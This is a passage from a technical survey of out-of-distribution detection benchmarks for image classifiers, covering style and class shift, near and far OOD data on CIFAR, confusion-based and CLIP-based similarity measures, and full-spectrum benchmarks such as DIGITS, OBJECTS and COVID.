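The order of difficulty also depends on the image style. *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) repeated the experiment with clipart in place of sketches and with smaller images. An ordinary softmax classifier had an AUROC of 72.3% on real-B, 66.4% on clipart-A and 77.0% on clipart-B. Clipart of known classes was therefore harder to detect than photographs of new ones, and the same was true for the paper's two new methods. However, the caption of its results table repeats the order given by Hsu and colleagues.

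Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) also reject the order in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, arguing that difficulty depends on how close the classes and the domains are. Their experiments do not compare the two shifts directly, because they use AUROC for new classes and a different measure for changes of domain. The results do show how much the difficulty of semantic shift alone can vary. With MSP, the AUROC for five unseen dog breeds was 61.1% when the network learned from scratch and 88.7% when it had first trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the "unseen" breeds.

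### Should a detector flag a sketch of a known object?

This design counts every flagged sketch in sketch-A as a correct detection, even if the classifier would name it correctly. *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning* goes further. It trains a classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST and presents the method's rejection of SVHN house numbers as a strength, while noting that both datasets show the digits 0 to 9.

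Images in unfamiliar styles may be worth flagging because accuracy falls steeply on them. In Peng and colleagues' tests on all 345 classes, a network trained on photographs correctly named 80.1% of new photographs but only 38.8% of sketches. Rejecting a thousand sketches would prevent about 612 wrong answers but also discard 388 right ones, which is worthwhile if errors have serious consequences.

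But that accuracy depends on the model, and better training can raise it. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on controlled mixtures of styles. Training almost entirely on natural images gave 19.5% accuracy on sketches. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model gets no credit for this improvement on a benchmark that treats all sketches as OOD. The full-spectrum benchmarks described in a later section avoid this by counting such images as ID.

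Hsu and colleagues' stated aim was narrower than their test. For known classes in a new form, they ask how a model can "reject a low confidence prediction", which would leave confident, correct answers alone. Techapanurak and Okatani focus on the classifier's accuracy. They imagine an outdoor camera whose pictures slowly deteriorate, and want an alarm only if the classifier starts making more mistakes. Since the deterioration affects many pictures, they average the OOD score over a batch and use the average to predict the error rate.

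They tested this on ImageNet pictures with 19 kinds of artificial damage, using six kinds to fit the predictor and 13 to test it. Predictions based on MSP were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.1 for the Mahalanobis distance and 11.0 for a method that measures how easily a separate classifier can tell old images from new ones. Evidently, a score can be good for detecting a shift but poor for predicting how much the shift harms performance.

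### Two axes with a detection task for each

Hsu and colleagues estimate a single quantity, whether an input is ID, and concede that a model generally cannot tell their two cases apart. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead treat the two shifts as "orthogonal" axes and test detection on each separately. They describe an image by its attributes, such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes, Y_S, determine the class. The covariate attributes, Y_C, can vary freely without changing it. The two tasks are then to notice

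- semantic shift, when p_test(Y_S) ≠ p_train(Y_S);
- covariate shift, when p_test(Y_C) ≠ p_train(Y_C).

In their example, a car's vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift, and nightfall is a covariate shift. They want a warning about both, because the system is likely to do worse at night even if it knows everything on the road. (Elsewhere in the paper they require P(X) to stay the same in semantic shift, which rules out the bicycle.)

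For semantic shift, they use the benchmark of Vaze and colleagues, whose bird pictures come from a collection called CUB. The benchmark's ImageNet version takes the 1,000 usual classes as known and draws unknown ones from the much larger ImageNet-21K. For covariate shift, they use damaged photographs (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R), and Waterbirds, whose birds come from CUB. With ordinary training, the AUROC of MSP and of the largest raw logit was:

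| Test | Shift | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | covariate | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-R | covariate | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, easy / hard | covariate | 81.7% / 75.3% | 81.9% / 75.2% |
| ImageNet, new classes, easy / hard | semantic | 80.2% / 75.0% | 80.3% / 75.1% |
| CUB, new species, easy / hard | semantic | 88.1% / 79.4% | 88.3% / 79.3% |

Neither shift is harder to detect in general. Damaged photographs are harder to detect than new ImageNet classes, while artistic renditions are about as easy to detect as new classes, or easier. As with DeConf-C, the score that seems better improves mainly at detecting changes in appearance. Switching from MSP to the largest logit adds six points on ImageNet-R and almost nothing on new classes.

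Testing the two shifts separately also exposed a weakness in outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about extra images. On small tests with CIFAR-10 as ID, it raised the average AUROC of the largest logit from 94.4% to 98.6%. On the large tests, it lowered the averages for both shifts. The semantic shift average fell from 84.1% to 80.8% or 71.1%, depending on the extra images. Wang and colleagues found that the method works when those images resemble the OOD test images, which is much harder to arrange for ImageNet.

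They acknowledge that a classifier should ideally cope with covariate shift, and propose outlier-aware accuracy, a measure that rewards this. It is the share of all test images that the system either accepts and classifies correctly or flags when the classifier would have been wrong. The system should therefore accept a sketch of a dog that the classifier labels correctly. Averaged over thresholds, MSP scored 0.661 and the largest logit 0.658, a tiny difference, whereas the largest logit was clearly better at detecting covariate shift. A later section examines definitions of ID that depend on the model's answer.

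### Are the axes independent?

Every class in DomainNet comes in every style, so class and style are independent by construction. However, how clearly a new class stands out to a detector may still depend on whether the images are photographs or sketches.

Hsu and colleagues compared each set only with real-A, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how well a score separates sketch-B from sketch-A. Suppose the scores in each set follow a normal distribution with the same spread, if necessary after rescaling. If Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, then

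AUROC(B against A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC of B) − Φ⁻¹(AUROC of A))

For MSP on sketches, this is Φ(0.91 − 0.69), or about 59%. The table sets the estimates beside the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' photograph-trained network, a different and larger model:

| Style | Accuracy after training on photographs | MSP, unknown against known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.1% | 75% (measured) |
| Sketches | 38.8% | 59% (estimated) |
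| Infographics | 22.2% | 54% (estimated) |
| Quick drawings | 6.4% | 52% (estimated) |

The estimates for DeConf-C in the three drawn styles are within a point of these. New classes are barely detected as the style moves away from photographs, probably because the classifier no longer recognises the known ones either. It is therefore misleading to say that both shifts together are easiest, since the detector flags sketch-B mainly because the images are sketches, and hardly because the objects are new. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023) poses the harder problem, in which a detector trained without any sketches has to pick out houses and people as new classes among sketches.

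Class and style can also be correlated in the training data. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP on sketches of some DomainNet classes and tested it on sketches of others. When the training data also included the other styles, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly below the 30.1% reached without any sketches. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when they replaced the sketches in the training data with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test. They suspect that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched.

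The definitions of Wang and colleagues miss this kind of shift because they consider each set of attributes separately. Suppose the training set is half photographed dogs and half sketched cats, and the test set is half sketched dogs and half photographed cats. Both sets have equal shares of dogs and cats, and of photographs and sketches, so by these definitions there is no shift on either axis. But a classifier that labels every sketch a cat and every photograph a dog is right on every training picture and wrong on every test picture.

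### When the style is the label

Ahmed and Courville's argument that the task determines what is semantic also applies to style. If the task is to sort paintings into Impressionist and Cubist, the style belongs to Y_S and the object to Y_C. A Cubist guitar and a Cubist face have the same label, and a Surrealist face belongs to a new class. If DomainNet were used to sort images by medium, with "photograph" and "painting" as the label set, real-B would change from semantic shift to covariate-shifted ID, and sketch-A would change from covariate-shifted ID to semantic shift.

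Techapanurak and Okatani likewise let the application determine what counts as class and what counts as domain. Even a list of object names contains borderline cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which grades both shifts by degree, points out that "beach" and "snow" are labels in ImageNet-21K but might be only backgrounds in another dataset.

This adjustment isn't possible under a definition that ignores the task. Under the frequency-based definitions of Viviers and colleagues, a difference only in brushwork between two versions of a composition would count as covariate shift, even for a classifier whose labels depend on brushwork. Wang and colleagues' framework can put brushwork in Y_S, but it still requires the label to be a function of the image's attributes. A skilful modern imitation may look exactly like an Impressionist painting, and whether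 it belongs to the class depends on whether "Impressionist" means a manner of painting or a group of nineteenth-century painters.

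## CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and house numbers: near and far data

Hsu and colleagues divided DomainNet's classes by number, so their test cannot show whether a new class is harder to detect when it resembles a known one. The benchmarks built around CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 address this by sorting OOD images into near and far groups. Researchers usually expect near data to be harder to detect than far data. But they disagree about what makes data near, and in one standard test the most common score does worse on the far group.

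### The standard pairs

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size in a hundred other classes, such as leopards, bottles and oranges. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, use 9,000 of its test images as ID data, and take OOD data from six other collections:

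| Collection | Content | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | objects, animals and plants | near |
| Tiny ImageNet | shrunken photographs of objects | near |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | far |
| SVHN | house numbers | far |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | far |
| Places365 | scenes | far |

When CIFAR-100 supplies the known classes, CIFAR-10 takes its place in the near group and the rest of the table stays the same.

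Zhang and colleagues base the CIFAR grouping on what the images show. The near collections show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far collections of digits, textures and scenes differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics, which the researchers say makes them easier to detect. They treat "near" and "far" as equivalent to "hard" and "easy". This equivalence can be tested on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it is true by construction because they assign the groups by detector performance.

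Following an earlier benchmark, they removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their classes overlapped with CIFAR's. They also set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning detectors, so that tuning and testing use different classes.

### Measuring nearness by confusion

Zhang and colleagues credit the division into near and far to Ahmed and Courville. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) gave an early explicit definition in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They call OOD data near if it is "meaningfully similar" to the known data and far if it is unrelated. In their medical example, a patient with an unusual combination of diseases is near and a broken sensor is far. They expect near cases to be more common in practice and object that a single AUROC per pair of datasets hides how well a detector performs on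 near cases.

To put a number on similarity, they train several classifiers on the known and unknown classes together and measure how often these mistake unknown images for known classes. If p_j(k | x) is the probability that classifier j gives to class k for image x, the average over N classifiers is

c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x)

For a set D of unknown test images and a set C of known classes, the confusion log probability (CLP) is

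CLP = log( (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} Σ_{k in C} c_k(x) )

The inner sum is the total probability of the known classes for one image. The outer sum averages this over the images, and the natural logarithm spreads out the very small values. A CLP close to zero indicates near out-of-distribution data, and a very negative CLP indicates far data.

Suppose the known classes are dogs and cats, the unknown classes are foxes and oranges, and two classifiers are trained on all four. For one fox photograph, the first classifier gives 0.22 to "dog" and 0.04 to "cat", and the second gives 0.10 and 0.04. These average to 0.16 for "dog" and 0.04 for "cat", so the known classes receive 0.20 in total. If the totals for two more fox photographs are 0.08 and 0.02, the mean is 0.10 and the CLP of foxes is log 0.10, or −2.3. Three orange photographs with totals of 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001 have a mean of 0.0002 and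 a CLP of −8.5.

Because the CLP averages probabilities before taking the logarithm, a few images can determine the result. If one of the three "oranges" were a mislabelled dog that received 0.30, the CLP of oranges would also be −2.3. The CLP also depends on the other classes in the training mixture, since adding wolves could draw probability away from "dog". Winkens and colleagues would ideally train on data representative of all possible images, but in practice they trained five networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise, which together have 486 classes.

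CLP requires labelled images of the unknown classes, so it can describe a test but cannot serve as a detector.

### Leopards are near and oranges are far

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the CLP of individual CIFAR-100 classes runs from −7.4 to −0.8, which means the networks assign between 0.06% and 45% of the probability to the known classes. Leopards are near because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees are far because it has nothing like them. When Winkens and colleagues clustered all 486 classes by how often the networks confused them, oranges and apples were closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes. They therefore label this pair of datasets "near and far", whereas OpenOOD counts all of CIFAR-100 as near.

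They compared two detectors. Both score an image by how well its internal features fit a Gaussian distribution for the closest known class. The baseline uses an ordinary classifier, which may discard any feature it doesn't need for telling the known classes apart. The other adds contrastive training, in which the network also learns to match altered copies of the same image and to separate them from all other images. It also uses slightly softened training labels. The table gives the AUROC of both:

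| Known | Unknown | CLP of the unknown classes | Baseline | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 81.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 82.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.3 to −7.6 | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | −15.7 | 99.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | −12.1 to −4.4 | 51.8% | 82.0% |
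| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −8.6 to −6.4 | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | noise | −15.1 | 53.9% | 99.9% |

When CIFAR-10 is the known data, detection improves roughly as confusion falls. When CIFAR-100 is the known data, the baseline detects pure noise only slightly better than chance and less well than it detects CIFAR-10, even though noise is the farthest data in the table. A network trained on labelled examples of noise almost never mistakes it for an object, but a detector that has never seen noise can still miss it. CLP measures how well a network trained on two sets of classes can separate them, which is different from how easily a detector can spot the unknown classes without examples.

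Within CIFAR-100, CLP does predict where contrastive training helps most. The gain was largest, 18 AUROC points, for images with a CLP above −5. The method still could not distinguish pickup trucks and buses from CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks. These classes were also among the hardest for the networks trained on all the labels. The difficulty with pickup trucks may come from the class names, since many people would call a pickup a truck.

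CLP is less reliable for far datasets. The networks recognise SVHN, Places365 and noise almost perfectly, so the differences between these datasets' scores depend on the tiny probabilities left for other classes. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of these datasets is only as reliable as the networks' calibration, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities match real frequencies.

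### Four meanings of near

CLP is one way to measure visual similarity. Benchmark papers also call data near for four other reasons, which often apply together but do not have to.

One reason CIFAR-100 counts as near to CIFAR-10 is that their class names are related, as "leopard" is to "cat". OpenOOD's rule for CIFAR is looser and requires only that an image show a specific object, so an orange counts as near even though CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles.

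CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same source, a larger collection called Tiny Images, so Zhang and colleagues expect very little covariate shift between them. Every near group in their OpenOOD benchmark includes at least one dataset from the same source as the ID data. Tiny ImageNet comes from ImageNet, not Tiny Images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues define near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having a significant covariate shift. *AOE* (2026), which proposes a way of training with extra OOD images, describes the groups similarly. Among the standard pairs, only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come close to having only a semantic shift. The definitions also combine differences in class and appearance, so they have no clear place for mixed cases. An orange from CIFAR-100 would be near although its class is unrelated to anything in CIFAR-10, and a sketch of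 a leopard would be far although leopards resemble cats.

The remaining meaning is a small distance in a feature space. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, passed each dataset through CLIP and computed four distances from the known data. Two of them compare the datasets as wholes. One of these is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each dataset by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

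FD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The other two distances concern individual images. They measure how far an image lies, on average, from the closest known class, represented either by the mean of its images or by its name. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, three of the distances were:

| Unknown data | Fréchet distance | To closest class mean | To closest class name | Group |
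|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.79 | near |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.81 | near |
| SVHN | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 | mid |
| Places365 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.83 | far |
| Textures | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.82 | far |

SVHN changes group. As a whole it is the farthest dataset from CIFAR-10, but its images lie closer to some known class than those of Tiny ImageNet do, and closer to the known class names than those of any other dataset in the table. OpenOOD calls it far, and the clustering puts it in the middle. If Tiny ImageNet supplies the known classes, SVHN becomes far, while Places365 and Textures move from far to mid. Similar content doesn't guarantee the same group either. LSUN and iSUN show scenes, as Places365 does, yet they are mid for CIFAR-10 and near for Tiny ImageNet. (When the known data are MNIST digits, a benchmark described in the next section even counts house numbers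 as ID.)

The order of the datasets by distance is fairly stable across three versions of CLIP, except when distance is measured to class names, a measure Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier advise against using alone. The number of groups is less certain. A score for how cleanly the groups separate was 0.46 for three groups and 0.45 for two, and on ImageNet their rule selected two.

They argue that a middle group is useful because different scores do best in it. For a fine-tuned transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data, eight scores tied for best on far data under OpenOOD's two groups. With three groups, one score was best on mid data and two tied for best on far data. But the two-group version also left out LSUN and iSUN, which make up most of the mid group, so the clearer winners may partly reflect those datasets.

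The meanings can be set side by side for CIFAR-10:

| Unknown images | Related classes? | Same source? | CLIP group | Semantic shift only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards in CIFAR-100 | yes | yes | near (whole dataset) | yes |
| Oranges in CIFAR-100 | no | yes | near (whole dataset) | yes |
| Tiny ImageNet | some | no | near | no |
| SVHN | no | no | mid | no |
| Places365 | no | no | far | no |

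### Are far data easier to detect?

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the answer depends on the known classes and the score. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
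|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20% | 89.72% | 58.69% | 69.39% |
| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 74.98% | 81.70% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | 88.30% | 81.41% |

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, all five methods do better on far data than on near data. With CIFAR-100, MSP does 2.5 points worse on far data than on near data, a gap several times larger than the variation between the three training runs. The energy score also does worse on far data, but by a smaller margin. The two methods that examine internal features directly still do better on far data, though mainly because they do so poorly on near data.

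The group averages hide differences between datasets. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the CIFAR-100 results for MSP by dataset. One near dataset scores 82.07%, higher than all four far ones (76.08% to 79.23%), while the other scores 78.47%, in the middle of the far range. Without the first dataset, near and far would differ by less than a point. These results are therefore better evidence that far data is no easier here than that it is harder. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) supports this reading. Over five runs, its standard classifiers scored 80.94% on near and 80.46% on far data with CIFAR-100, compared with 88.23% and 90.98% with CIFAR-10.

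Even with CIFAR-10, the far dataset Places365 is not especially easy to detect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis method scores 84.90% on Places365, almost the same as its 84.81% on the near dataset Tiny ImageNet, and between 90% and 93% on the other three far datasets.

The reversal for outlier exposure comes from its extra training images. They belong to ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they resemble the images in Tiny ImageNet, which is in the near group. The near score therefore partly measures this resemblance, and Wang and colleagues also found that the method depends on it. *AOE* changes how the extra images are labelled in training, which raises the far score from 81.41% to 86.04% and leaves the near score at about 88.3%.

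Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give a more general reason why a dataset's distance from the training data may not match how hard it is to detect. A detector fails when the classifier's own features place an unknown image among the known classes. A classifier that relies on texture or colour may be confident about an image that is far from the known classes in meaning but similar in texture or colour. A dataset that is near the training data by CLIP's features can also be easy to detect if it lacks those similarities.

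### The same pairs with pretrained networks

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K to detect CIFAR-10 images, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. This raised the AUROC from 85% to 96%. The AUROC reached 98.7% with one example image of each unknown class and 99.46% with ten per class.

These numbers measure something easier than detecting a truly new kind of object, so they don't show that the near problem was almost solved in 2021. Although the CIFAR-10 classes were new to the label set, the network had probably seen them before, because ImageNet-21K has many labelled photographs of animals and vehicles. The "unseen" dog breeds in Techapanurak and Okatani's test had the same problem. Once a detector receives example images of the unknown classes, the task is close to ordinary classification.

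More recent work often uses CLIP to compare images with the known class names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and *TINS* (2026) both add "negative" texts, which describe things outside the label set, and flag images that match these better than the known class names. Their AUROC on the two CIFAR pairs is shown beside the older results:

| Method | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown |
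|---|---|---|
| MSP, in Winkens and colleagues | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Contrastive training, in Winkens and colleagues | 92.9% | 78.3% |
| Pretrained transformer, in Fort and colleagues | not given | 96% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | 91.81% | 84.19% |
| *TINS* | 92.34% | 82.25% |

The 2026 methods do not beat the 2021 transformer, but they work from class names and negative texts, so the comparison doesn't mean that detection has got worse. Near data remain difficult for them. When CIFAR-100 is the known dataset, *TINS* wrongly accepts about half of the CIFAR-10 images at the usual threshold, but both methods detect MNIST digits almost perfectly.

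In every row with two results, detection is harder when CIFAR-100 is the known dataset. A symmetric distance between the datasets, such as the Fréchet distance in CLIP's features (0.159 in both directions), cannot explain this. Having more known classes probably gives a new object more chances to resemble one of them, and the classifier is also less sure of the known images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the classifier labeled 95% of the known images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100.

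CLIP does not make far data easier in every case. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested NegLabel, an earlier method based on negative texts, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. With one version of CLIP, its AUROC was 70.10% on near data and 66.77% on far data. They also compared several models on the same two unknown datasets, using MSP:

| Model, with CIFAR-100 known | CIFAR-10 (near) | SVHN (far) |
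|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned standard network | 83.16% | 81.25% |
| CLIP with class names only | 73.99% | 82.19% |
| CLIP features with a trained classifier | 79.90% | 93.30% |
| Average of all three | 84.32% | 93.75% |

House numbers are slightly harder than CIFAR-10 for the standard network and much easier for the two CLIP models, so the order of difficulty depends partly on the model. This is why Humblot-Renaux and colleagues combine them.

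### Near objects in object detection

An object-detection model draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and names the object. It can fail on an unknown object by giving it a known name or by not finding it at all. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that separates these two failures and sorts the unknown objects into near, far and farther.

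They started from an existing benchmark whose unknown images came from two large photo collections, COCO and Open Images. These images were supposed to contain no known objects, but they found unlabelled people and dining tables in some, and removed such images first by label and then by hand. For models trained on the 20 everyday classes of Pascal VOC, they put images of related objects in the near group, such as foxes and leopards (related to dogs and cats), zebras (to horses) and laptops (to televisions). They put the rest in the far group. The "farther" group consists of unknown objects for models trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. In CLIP's features, BDD100K is less similar to COCO and Open Images than Pascal VOC is.

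Near objects were the most likely to be mistaken for a known class, as in image classification, but they were also the easiest to find. On average, the systems correctly located and flagged about 14% of the unknown objects in the near group. In the farther group, this fell to about 3% for scores based on the model's outputs and about 9% for those based on its internal features. Montoya and colleagues suggest that models locate an object more easily when it looks like something they were trained to detect.

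The comparison between the near and far groups is cleaner than comparisons with the farther group, because the training data changes along with the distance in the farther group. A model trained on street scenes might miss a kitchen object for reasons unrelated to the object's resemblance to a car.

AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend across the three groups. Both metrics use only the boxes a model draws, and a standard model drew none in 59% of the images in one of the original unknown sets.

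## Digits, objects and chest X-rays: the first full-spectrum benchmarks

In the CIFAR tests of the previous section, the ID images come from the same collection as the training images, so the tests don't penalize a detector for flagging every picture that looks unfamiliar, even if it shows a known class. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added images of known classes with a changed appearance and required detectors to accept them. On their digit benchmark, a detector that was almost perfect in the old test did much worse than guessing.

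### Four groups of test data

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) credits Hsu and colleagues with bringing covariate shift into OOD detection, through a DomainNet test that counts sketches of known classes as OOD. Other benchmarks left such images out. Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that both choices contradict the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data.

They call their alternative full-spectrum detection and sort the data into four groups: training ID, covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD. A detector should accept both ID groups and flag both OOD groups. Near-OOD and far-OOD data both contain new classes, and according to the paper they "represent two different levels of covariate shift". Nearness therefore depends partly on appearance, unlike in Winkens and colleagues' confusion measure.

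| | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ID | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | BIMCV chest X-rays (2,443 positive, 2,501 negative) |
| Covariate-shifted ID | SVHN (26,032), USPS (9,298) | ImageNet-10 (10,000), CIFAR-10-C | X-rays from ActMed (132) and Hannover (243) |
| Near-OOD | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CT scans (544), bone X-rays (200) |
| Far-OOD | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, CIFAR-100-C | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Textures, Tiny ImageNet |

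The ID images in DIGITS all show the digits 0 to 9. They come from MNIST (handwriting on a plain background), USPS (digits scanned from American mail) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The near group contains letters in computer fonts (notMNIST) and small grey pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST). Both count as near because their backgrounds resemble MNIST's, so the benchmark treats clothes as no farther from digits than letters are. The far group consists of photographs of textures, objects and scenes.

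For OBJECTS, the researchers built ImageNet-10 by choosing five ImageNet classes for each CIFAR-10 class and taking 200 test images from each. "Cat", for example, includes tabby, Persian and Siamese cats. Some choices are loose, since "dog" includes the African hunting dog, which is a separate species. CIFAR-10-C is a copy of CIFAR-10 with artificial damage such as blur. The OOD groups mostly follow the usual CIFAR groups, but the far group also includes CIFAR-100-C, a damaged copy of CIFAR-100. The paper's description of OBJECTS includes no step to remove CIFAR-10's classes from Tiny ImageNet, so a detector may have to accept a dog from ImageNet-10 and flag one from Tiny ImageNet.

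The COVID benchmark simulates a system that learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and then has to work in other hospitals. X-rays from those hospitals are covariate-shifted ID data. Other medical images are near-OOD, and images with "drastic visual and concept differences", such as photographs of animals, are far-OOD.

Zhang and colleagues credit this work as the first to consider both kinds of shift. OpenOOD v1.5 includes an ImageNet version, which the next section describes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that version.

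### From 99.67% to 25.49%

In the classic test, where only MNIST digits count as ID, the energy score separates them from notMNIST letters with an AUROC of 99.67%. When SVHN and USPS digits also count as ID, the AUROC falls to 25.49%. An AUROC below 50% means that letters tend to score as more in-distribution than digits. A threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts 99.99% of the letters.

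A short calculation shows where the drop comes from. Because AUROC averages over pairs of images, its value for a mixed ID set is a weighted average over the parts. MNIST supplies 10,000 of the 45,330 digits in the test, or 22%, and the shifted digits make up the other 78%. If every digit counts equally and the scores of the MNIST digits and the letters stay as they were, then

0.2549 = 0.22 × 0.9967 + 0.78 × a

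where a is the AUROC of letters against shifted digits alone. This gives an a of about 4.5%. The energy score almost always treats a house number or a postal digit as more unusual than a letter.

The overall figure depends on the mixture. With equal numbers of MNIST and shifted digits, it would be about 52% for the same detector. SVHN's house numbers make up 57% of the digits, so they largely determine the result. The benchmark counts them as ID even when the classifier misreads them, and a small network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many.

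The drop is smaller for objects. The energy score averages 65.91% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in OBJECTS, compared with 87.58% in OpenOOD's test, which had no shifted images and used a different classifier. Yang, Zhou and Liu suggest the drop is smaller because a network has to learn more about the content of complex pictures than of simple digits.

### SEM: subtracting the style

Their own detector, SEM, tries to measure how familiar the content of an image is, whatever its style. Let x be the features in the network's top layer, which reflect both content and style. Let x_s be the part that concerns content and x_n the part that concerns style. If the two parts are independent, then

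p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n)

and the familiarity of the content is

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

A high SEM means that an image looks ID, so an OOD score in the sense used so far would be −SEM.

The style features come from the network's first layer. That layer applies filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel. For each channel, SEM records the mean and standard deviation of the responses over all positions. These numbers reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, but not the positions of the strokes. SEM then estimates p(x_n) with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training images, and p(x) with another mixture.

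Some invented numbers show the intended effect:

| Image | Content, log p(x_s) | Style, log p(x_n) | Both, log p(x) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| House number | −2 | −9 | −11 | −2 |
| Letter in MNIST's style | −8 | −1 | −9 | −8 |
| Photograph of a cat | −8 | −9 | −17 | −8 |

With log p(x) alone, the letter scores higher than the house number. Subtracting the style term gives both digits the same score and separates them from the letter and the cat.

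This works only if content and style are independent. In general, p(x)/p(x_n) equals p(x_s | x_n), how common the content is among images in that style. If a style never occurs in training, the data do not determine this probability, just as photographs of dogs do not determine P(y|x) for sketches. The estimated value then comes from the tails of the fitted Gaussians.

Using two different layers adds another difficulty, because the top layer may have already discarded part of the style. Subtracting all of log p(x_n) then removes too much. Suppose only half of the style term remains in log p(x). The letter then gets −8 − 0.5 + 1 = −7.5, the cat gets −8 − 4.5 + 9 = −3.5, and the MNIST digit gets −1.5. The cat now looks more familiar than the letter only because its style is more unusual.

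### Better on near data than on far data

The full-spectrum results, averaged over the datasets in each group, are as follows (AUROC):

| | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS, near | 36.12% | 33.77% | 31.56% | 69.76% | 88.47% |
| DIGITS, far | 54.93% | 54.11% | 54.20% | 67.53% | 69.73% |
| OBJECTS, near | 71.55% | 61.18% | 65.91% | 72.50% | 75.73% |
| OBJECTS, far | 72.27% | 72.23% | 67.01% | 74.38% | 78.42% |
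| COVID, near | 21.70% | 45.65% | 45.47% | 79.96% | 97.24% |
| COVID, far | 29.73% | 49.24% | 53.20% | 82.42% | 81.72% |

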